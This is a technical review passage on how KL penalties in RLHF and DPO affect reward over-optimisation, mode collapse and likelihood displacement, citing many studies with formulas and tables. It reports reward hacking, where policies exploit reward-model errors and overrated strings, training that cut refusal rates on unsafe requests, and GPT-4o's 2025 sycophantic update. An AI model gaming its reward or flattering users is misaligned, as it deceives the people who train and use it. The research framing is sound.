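Keeping updates small may require a penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, with errors rising during training. The KL term that prevented this penalised distance from the policy that generated the samples, so the result supports staying close to the last update rather than to the original model. Shah and colleagues found that penalising distance from the original model can also help. When responses came from policies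 several updates old, as they do in many large training systems, runs without a penalty could become unstable, while using either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss kept training stable.

In long runs, researchers sometimes replace the reference model with the current policy at intervals, as Liu and colleagues report doing in ProRL. This keeps each stretch of training in the range where the approximations work, but the changes to the policy accumulate. If each stretch reached its optimum with the same reward and β, N stretches would produce the reward-tilted distribution for β/N, with the original model as the reference.

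## Does the KL penalty stop models exploiting reward errors?

Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores should be accurate. Raheja and Pochhi also take the common view that one purpose of the penalty is to prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward.

The view that the KL penalty stops models exploiting reward errors can mean that a small KL divergence guarantees an accurate reward. It can also mean that a policy trained with the penalty writes better responses than one that reaches the same divergence without it, for instance by stopping early. These claims need different evidence, and neither has held up well.

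### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or PPO. They could score every response with the gold model during optimisation.

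The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Here a reflects the early gains, and b reflects how quickly errors overtake them. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they went to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

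Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. For it to fall, the errors must grow as the policy changes. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

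Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at each KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably change, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The theory predicts the higher proxy score, because the reward-tilted distribution has the highest proxy score possible at its KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings, and PPO's clipping was already slowing the policy's movement.

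### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

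With weak regularisation, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best within the first quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation and generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, as the IPO paper's argument about finite targets would suggest. Penalising length changed the performance curve, but performance still declined.

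Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer could not rely on them to decide when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the same gap in data coverage that Song and colleagues' counterexample relies on, since the loss doesn't stop a policy from favouring responses outside the data. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. In two-stage RLHF, an overrated response does harm only if the policy samples it, whereas under DPO any response that gains probability has by definition gained implicit reward.

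### How far a given dataset can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons, no policy can improve on the average reward by more than

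σ √( 2 min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The KL limit is the square-root law from the Bayesian view. The data limit comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log N), so the data limit is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). Choosing among the other responses gains nothing on average, because nothing is known about them.

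The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. The formula doesn't give the total useful divergence, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The √(log M) curve fitted clearly better than the log M curve only for the larger proxies. When M increases 500-fold over this range, √(log M) rises by only 40%, so the extra data has a modest effect on the peak.

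The proof also helps explain over-optimisation, because it describes a case where none occurs. Its reward model scores each response at its expected true reward, given the data. These scores are right on average for any policy that relies on them, so a shortage of data alone can make the gains from optimising harder level off, but can't make the results worse. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that is too confident about unfamiliar responses.

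Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 samples for each prompt rather than training a policy. This limits the KL divergence to 9 nats, whereas the summarisation policies in *Beyond RLHF* were between 15 and 65 nats from their reference models.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large error

Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses. For another policy π, the average error is at most

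√C · ε, where C = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

This follows from rewriting the average over π as an average over the reference model weighted by π/π_ref, then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of π/π_ref, so C is at least e^KL and can be far larger.

Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 10 points and scores every other response correctly. If the reference model writes that response once in a million times, ε is only 0.01. A policy that writes it 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats, but C is about 10,000 and the policy's average learned reward is 1 point too high. If all the responses are in fact equally good, this policy is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective at β = 0.86, so the KL penalty can fail to prevent exploitation even when the objective is optimized exactly.

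Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this inequality to bound the gap between the objective that a developer measures and its true value. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of three errors:

- **Sampling error.** This comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses, and it shrinks as either number grows.
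- **Reward shift.** This is √C · ε, the cost of applying the reward model to text unlike its training data.
- **KL clipping.** Some training code limits each log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ to reduce noise. The resulting error is at most β times the average amount removed, and more data doesn't reduce it.

The sampling term is small enough to be useful. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each, β = 0.1 and τ = 10, it is about 0.09 at 95% confidence. Choosing the best of several checkpoints on the same test prompts increases it only logarithmically with the number of checkpoints.

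The bound shows what can go wrong, but its reward-shift term is usually too large for the bound to certify a policy at the KL divergences common in RLHF. At 10 nats, √C is at least 148, so the term exceeds the reward's whole range of 1 unless ε is below 0.7% of that range. If ε is 5% of the range, the term exceeds 1 at any divergence above 6 nats, even when √C is at its minimum. A developer also can't calculate ε from comparisons, because they reveal only differences in reward.

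Tang and colleagues also derive a clipping threshold, τ, that balances noise against bias. In the example above, it would clip roughly the most extreme 6% of log-ratios. Clipping may be sensible for measurement, but it is risky in training because the most extreme ratios belong to the responses that the reward model's training data covers least. With β = 0.1 and τ = 10, the penalty cannot subtract more than one point from a response's reward, however improbable the response was under the reference model.

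### A chi-squared penalty

If C determines how much reward errors can grow, the natural remedy is to penalise C. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, do this for offline training with a method called χPO. A pure chi-squared penalty fails Wang and colleagues' condition for DPO's substitution, so Huang and colleagues add the KL penalty back. With u = π(y)/π_ref(y), the combined penalty averages

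f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u

over the reference model's responses. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the reward at the optimum is β times the slope of f, which is u + log u, plus a constant. χPO is therefore DPO with log u replaced by u + log u, plus a limit on how large the difference between two implicit rewards can be.

The change matters most for large ratios, where u is much larger than log u. If a very rare response has a learned reward 1 point above that of every other response, then at β = 0.1 the KL-regularised optimum makes it about 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO's optimum makes it about 9 times as likely.

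The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy one might have wanted. Let C now be the coverage constant of that comparison policy, n the number of comparisons and Π a finite class of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's true average reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

B √( C ln(|Π|/δ)/n ) + βC + B² ln(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

The middle term is the performance lost to caution, and the last is the performance lost to over-optimisation. The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy (single-policy concentrability), so poor coverage of other candidates doesn't weaken it. The guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class.

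The proof works because the penalty eventually outgrows the possible error as C increases. The reward model may overrate the learned policy by up to ε√C, where C is that policy's own value, while the penalty subtracts βC. The error minus the penalty therefore never exceeds ε²/(4β). A KL penalty can't guarantee such a bound, because it may grow no faster than the logarithm of C, which is slower than √C.

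Huang and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences, comparisons between the reference model's own responses, and a class Π that contains the optimum for the combined penalty. The factor B grows as e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, so it is at least 22,000 when R is 5. Like the theorems in *Beyond RLHF*, the guarantee is useful for showing how the error scales, not for the number it gives. The best β also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee when preferences need not follow a single reward, as in Nash learning.

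One of their examples has four responses, two of them rare. The learner knows that one of the rare responses is excellent and the other is bad, but not which is which. There is about a 14% chance that none of 1,000 comparisons includes either rare response, and the learner may then guess wrong. The table shows the result at β = 0.05.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
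|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

The average true reward is 0.25 for the reference model, 0.02 for DPO and 0.50 for χPO. Two-stage RLHF with the same learned reward would match DPO. A better choice of β mostly fixes the problem, though. At β = 0.145, DPO produces the safe response 94% of the time and its average true reward is 0.47. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every value of β.

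They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

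The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at the usual setting of one pass with β = 0.05. χPO's advantage appears at bad settings, partly because the same β restrains χPO more than DPO, and its policies did stay closer to the reference model. A DPO run with a larger β, chosen to match χPO's KL divergence, would show whether the chi-squared term does anything that a stronger KL penalty could not. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The robust effective reward of Hahami and colleagues serves the same purpose but, unlike χPO, needs an uncertainty estimate for each response.

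### Heavy-tailed errors

In the one-in-a-million example, the error was limited to 10 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with no limit, treating the learned reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, as it does in a power law.

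Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model because of its errors. Pick a very high score t, and let the policy write responses that score above t with probability c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. Each of these responses earns at least t, so the average learned reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most roughly

(c/t) · log( 1/P(t) ),

where P(t) is the probability that the reference model scores above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

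If c = 10, t = 1,000,000 and P(t) = 1/t³, the policy gains at least 10 points of learned reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With the lighter tail P(t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy changes one response in 100,000, so average quality barely changes unless true quality is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

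The reward-tilted distribution doesn't exist here because its normalising constant Z is infinite at every β. The KL-regularised objective therefore has no maximum, however large β is. Limiting the learned reward gives it a maximum, which is another reason to clip the reward. But clipping is harmful where true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent trained on clipped profits and losses would have no incentive to stop a loss from growing once it passed the limit.

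With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the result is reassuring. If quality has no upper limit, it grows without bound as β approaches zero. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that errors depend on quality. Even an unbiased reward is not enough. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is noisy for responses within one standard deviation of average and exact for the rest. Responses with ever higher scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle. (Their paper says that the average quality of such responses approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, but it still stops growing.)

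To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat were close to a normal distribution, which suggests a light tail. Scores for random strings of tokens were also close to normal for the smaller model, but ambiguous for the larger one. They then searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 and its KL divergence by about 13 nats, so the penalty would outweigh the gain.

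This is decent evidence that those two models were safe from the catastrophic case, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. Scores can look normal even when the errors in them do not, and 16,000 samples reveal little about events rarer than one in 16,000. However, the theorem does not show that training would find the bad policies it proves exist. In the example with P(t) = 1/t³, the reference model would write a response scoring above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a policy would have to reach such scores through intermediate steps.

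### What a KL figure tells a developer

A KL value is most useful within one pipeline. When Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A developer who has found that peak once, using judgements they trust, can reasonably stop similar runs near the same divergence. They would need to find the peak again after changing the reward model or the amount of preference data.

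The same KL divergence can mean different amounts of over-optimization in different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. The total divergence also doesn't show what has changed in the policy. If the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Hi" and the policy opens all of them that way, the divergence is at least 4.6 nats, yet the reward may be unaffected. The policy that exploited a rare, overrated response had moved only 1.06 nats.

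One way to test the case for the penalty more directly is to train current models against the same reward model with different values of β, including zero, and with a chi-squared penalty, saving checkpoints at matching KL divergences. People, or a stronger judge that played no part in training, would then compare the responses. If the penalty does more than early stopping, they should prefer the responses from the penalised checkpoints.

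Another test is to collect fresh judgements on the policy's own responses and group them by log-ratio. If the usual argument for the penalty is right, the reward model's accuracy should fall as the ratio rises. If accuracy is just as poor at low ratios, staying close to the reference model offers little protection. Researchers should also separately judge the highest-scoring responses from a very large sample, because a heavy tail of errors would appear there first. Aouad and colleagues predict that the useful KL divergence should grow by about 2.3 nats with ten times as many comparisons. Repeating the experiment with that many would test their prediction during real policy training.

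## How well do the theories predict what trained models write?

A developer with a perfect reward would still want to know how much training can change a model's writing, and in which direction. The reward-tilted distribution specifies both exactly for an idealised policy. Experiments support some of its predictions, but real models also change in ways that the formula rules out or doesn't cover.

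### How far training can suppress a behaviour

At the exact optimum, training multiplies the probability of each response by

π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) = e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it is at most e^(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The numerator is at least e^(r_min/β). The factor is therefore never smaller than

e^(−(r_max − r_min)/β).

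With rewards between 0 and 2 and β = 1, no response can become more than e² ≈ 7.4 times rarer. In the three-response example, the worst response, A, became 2.8 times rarer, falling from 50% to 17.9%. A would come close to the limit only if the reference model almost always wrote top-reward responses. The same limit holds for a whole behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions, because it holds for every response that shows the behaviour. If the reference model gives such instructions once in 1,000 responses, the optimal model gives them at least once in 7,400.

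A smaller β quickly loosens the limit. At β = 0.1 it is a factor of 485 million, which hardly restricts a developer. Errors in the reward model are a more serious obstacle. A response with the highest reward never becomes less likely, because Z cannot exceed e^(r_max/β). If the reward model gives the highest reward to 1% of the dangerous responses above, the optimal model writes one of that 1% at least once in 100,000 responses, however small β is.

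These limits describe an exact optimum for each prompt, but training maximises an average over prompts. Suppose a policy matches the optimum on 999 of 1,000 prompts and always writes A on the other. At β = 1, its score is only 0.0017 below the best possible, so a nearly perfect score guarantees little about its output on any one prompt. Prompts outside the training distribution don't affect the score.

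### Variety at the optimum

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every response nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because the optimal policy in the three-response example at β = 0.1 almost always writes C.

Small values of β have this effect because they magnify differences in reward. Suppose people choose one answer over another 70% of the time, and the reference model writes both equally often. With a perfect Bradley–Terry reward, the optimal model writes the more popular answer 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better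 response about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that the reference model writes equally often. At such settings, even perfect optimization of the developer's objective produces narrow output.

They also derive the value of β at which two responses become equally likely:

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ).

In a simulation, one good response had a reward of 0.75 and another, which the reference model wrote less often, had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the trained policy would favour the first response when β was above 0.132 and the second when β was below it. As predicted, the policy favoured the first at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

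The reference model is another source of imbalance. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, but the reference model writes the second 99 times as often. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the first answer only 1.5% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They stress that neither a perfect reward model nor replacing KL with another f-divergence prevents it.

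To see whether this happens in practice, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. However, these figures compare the probabilities of particular strings, which can differ greatly from how often a model expresses each opinion. A model could be 99 times as likely to write one sentence recommending tea as one sentence recommending coffee, and still recommend coffee half the time by wording the recommendation differently.

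Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the optimal policy is proportional to e^r. This is the objective that *Beyond RLHF* derives, with γ = 1 and no KL term. On OPT-1.3B it produced gibberish, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF, because most possible strings are meaningless. They therefore restored the KL penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. This version reduced the average divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 nats for OPT. The formula correctly predicted a bias towards the reference model, but the divergence is measured on pairs of strings, so it cannot show whether more opinions survived.

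### Variety after real training

When several answers earn the same reward, the formula predicts that training will leave their relative frequencies unchanged at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

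This result conflicts with the formula unless the starting model almost never printed the other number. The path that training takes explains the result better, because gradient steps on expected reward widen the gap in probability between equally good answers. In many runs, raising the reward of the rarer answer kept both numbers in use.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This doesn't work as an objective because the probabilities cancel, so every policy that can produce all the outcomes gets the same score. It can work as an update rule if the training code treats the divisor as a constant. The policy then converges to producing outcomes in proportion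 to their rewards.

Other researchers blame the reverse KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to minimising it with a policy that cannot represent the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with a reverse-KL penalty used a single style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty preserved several. This seems to conflict with the argument by GX-Chen and colleagues that the direction of the KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. However, their argument concerns the optimum, and the two penalties also behave differently during training. Once a policy stops writing a certain kind of solution, a penalty estimated on its own samples doesn't reflect the loss. A forward-KL penalty estimated on the original model's responses does, because those responses still include that kind of solution.

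Lambert, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, says the opposite, that reverse KL preserves a model's earlier knowledge. The claims are compatible because forward KL makes a policy cover whichever distribution it is compared with. In supervised fine-tuning that distribution is the new data, which can displace old knowledge, whereas in *The Choice of Divergence* it is the original model. To predict forgetting, one therefore needs to know which distribution the policy has to cover, as well as whether the divergence is "mode-seeking" or "mode-covering".

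The measured loss of variety also depends on the metric. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward, GRPO reduced the average number of functionally distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. Differences in meaning shrank by about 12%, while variety in wording increased. With their corrected reward and a forward-KL penalty, the number of distinct answers rose to 4.62, but differences in meaning remained smaller than in the starting model.

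### Training a model to take one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined what happens to views that training opposes. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, covering six pairs of opposite values. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each value in a pair, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model towards each value, making twelve runs, and tested each copy on questions it had not seen.

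One study measured which side the model took when the prompt was neutral (its default), whether it would argue for either side when told to (its steerability), and whether it could recognise which answer expressed a given value. Supervised fine-tuning moved Llama 3.1's default to the trained side on nearly every question. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%.

The RLHF runs can be compared with the formula. Each figure below is an average over the twelve runs with unanimous labels. The last column shows the total probability the model gave to the two letters that stood for the answers. This total was 91–95% before training.

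| β | Takes the trained side | Probability on the two letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% |

The default broadly follows the formula. With a large β, the models stayed on the side the original model favoured, because the reward was too weak to outweigh that preference. The formula also implies that a smaller reward gap needs a smaller β to reverse the same initial preference. When the team trained against the original model's preference for equal voice over hierarchy, the median reward gap was 0.42, and the default switched sides between β = 0.05 and 0.02. For the preference for cooperation over competition, the gap was 0.08 and the default switched between 0.01 and 0.005, though the switch did not hold at 0.001. An initial preference of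 about 8 to 16 nats would explain both switches. This is only a rough check, since the team ran each setting once.

Azar and colleagues argued that when every label agrees, DPO's optimum eliminates the losing response at any β, while β still has some influence if a reward model's scores are finite. As they predicted for DPO, training GPT-4.1 mini with it on unanimous labels moved the model's default almost completely to the trained side at every β from 2 to 0.05. The RLHF runs used a different model, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

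The loss of steerability is harder for the theories to explain. The formula treats each prompt separately, and the training prompts didn't tell the model which side to take, so the formula makes no prediction about prompts that do. It also doesn't explain how the loss of steerability varied with β. When Llama answered in its own words, a judge model rated from 1 to 7 how well it argued for the side it was given. The average rating started at 6.28 and fell during training at every β. It ended at 4.31 with β = 0.1 and 5.38 with β = 0.001, so steerability fell more with the much stronger KL penalty.

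This conflicts with the idea that β controls how much a model changes overall, but the design of the penalty may explain it. Dierking and colleagues calculated both the reward and the KL divergence after rescaling the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one, so the penalty limited only changes in the balance between those answers. The last column of the table shows that the models drifted far from their usual behaviour in other respects, even when β was large. A penalty on everything the models write might have preserved more of their steerability.

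Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep minority views in a model's default responses. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from those proportions. They prove that, at the optimum, the penalty changes how often each perspective appears but not RLHF's distribution of responses within each perspective. No perspective in the developer's target disappears as β approaches zero. For example, with a 50–50 target, a penalty weight of 1 and a difference of 1 between the best rewards on each side, the less rewarded side would still appear 27% of the time. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an approximate version of the method moved the mix of views closer to the target while training rewarded a different value.

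### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls when the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, even if the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, the loss falls if the preferred response drops from 40% to 20% and the rejected one from 40% to 2%, while all other responses rise from 20% to 78%. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement".

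Under the reward-tilted formula, a preferred response can harmlessly lose probability. In the three-response example, people prefer B to A, but B loses probability at the optimum because C is better still. However, if a policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, a gradient step on a single comparison would always make the preferred response more likely, because it would raise that response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest unchanged.

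Language models don't behave this way. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The table shows the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
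| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The way a model scores tokens explains this result. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with a hidden state, which summarises the text so far. Training on a comparison moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose one coordinate measures how negative a word is and another how mild it is, with No at (2, 1), Never at (3, 0) and Yes at (−2, 1). If No is preferred to Never, the direction is (−1, 1). A step in that direction lowers No's score by 1 and Never's by 3, and raises Yes's score by 3. Because No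 is less negative than Never, the step favours less negative words, and Yes is the least negative of the three.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the CHES score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

Their theory predicts that a higher score means more displacement. They tested this by training models on sets of 512 comparisons with different scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Neither the amount of text shared by the two responses in a comparison nor the similarity of their final hidden states was useful for predicting displacement. The score's success was not guaranteed, because the derivation treats hidden states as if training could adjust them freely.

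Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Refusal rates fell instead, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation loss also raised them, but by less.

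Gopalan and colleagues later showed that the best response can lose probability even at DPO's exact minimum, so displacement can occur without an unlucky training path. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Pairs whose responses differ more help when similar responses push the policy the wrong way, while a more balanced set of comparisons helps when the policy cannot fit them all.

Both groups explain displacement by the limits that shared parameters place on a policy. The main unified theories assume a policy without these limits, so at best they can accommodate the finding afterwards. The coverage explanation comes closest to predicting it, because it implies that an offline loss doesn't control responses outside the data. By contrast, if No lost probability to Yes during online training, the policy would soon sample Yes, and an accurate reward model would give it a low score.

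### New questions and formats

The effects of training can spread well beyond the training prompts. Dierking and colleagues kept all questions about work and family out of training. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama chose the trained side on 99% of the questions in both areas, and on 100% of new questions about topics covered in training. The training questions were all multiple-choice, but Llama's free-text answers also shifted toward the trained side. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, their average rose from 4.00 to 6.09.

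Their reward models generalised in a similar way. Each learned from 219 to 254 comparisons, with one label per question. When a quarter of the labels favoured the opposite side, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on 92–100% of the training questions and on 83–100% of questions about work and family. A model that fitted every label would have scored the majority's side higher on 75% of the training questions. The reward models learned a general rule that contradicted many of the labels, so the minority's view was largely missing from the reward before any policy was trained on it.

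This supports an assumption behind the maximum-likelihood view, that networks learn simple functions from few examples. But that view doesn't predict which simple function a network will learn. A reward model could have learned to prefer a style of wording instead of a value, and both rules might have fitted the training labels equally well. The finding that DPO's implicit rewards rely more on superficial wording suggests that DPO is more likely to learn the wrong rule. Dierking and colleagues did not test that possibility, because they compared answers with different values.

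The lost abilities had not disappeared completely. Shortly before the end of fine-tuning, Llama followed both instructions on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. But when told to argue for the opposing side in its own words, it scored 4.89 out of 7, slightly on that side. The team then trained the final model only to recognise which answer expressed which value. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability exceeded 90%, and the model's default remained mostly on the trained side. This quick recovery suggests that much of the underlying knowledge had survived, although the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may have made recovery easier.

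### Reward signals in deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

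Under the reward-tilted formula, a modest change in the weight of one reward could have a large effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.1 higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and the flattering answer scores 0.3 higher on user ratings. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.04 higher overall. If their weight is 0.5, it scores 0.05 lower. With β = 0.02 and a reference model that writes both equally often, the optimal policy writes the candid answer 88% of the time at the first weight and 8% at the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the rewards or the strength of any KL penalty. The formula is consistent with what happened, but nobody used it to predict the outcome.

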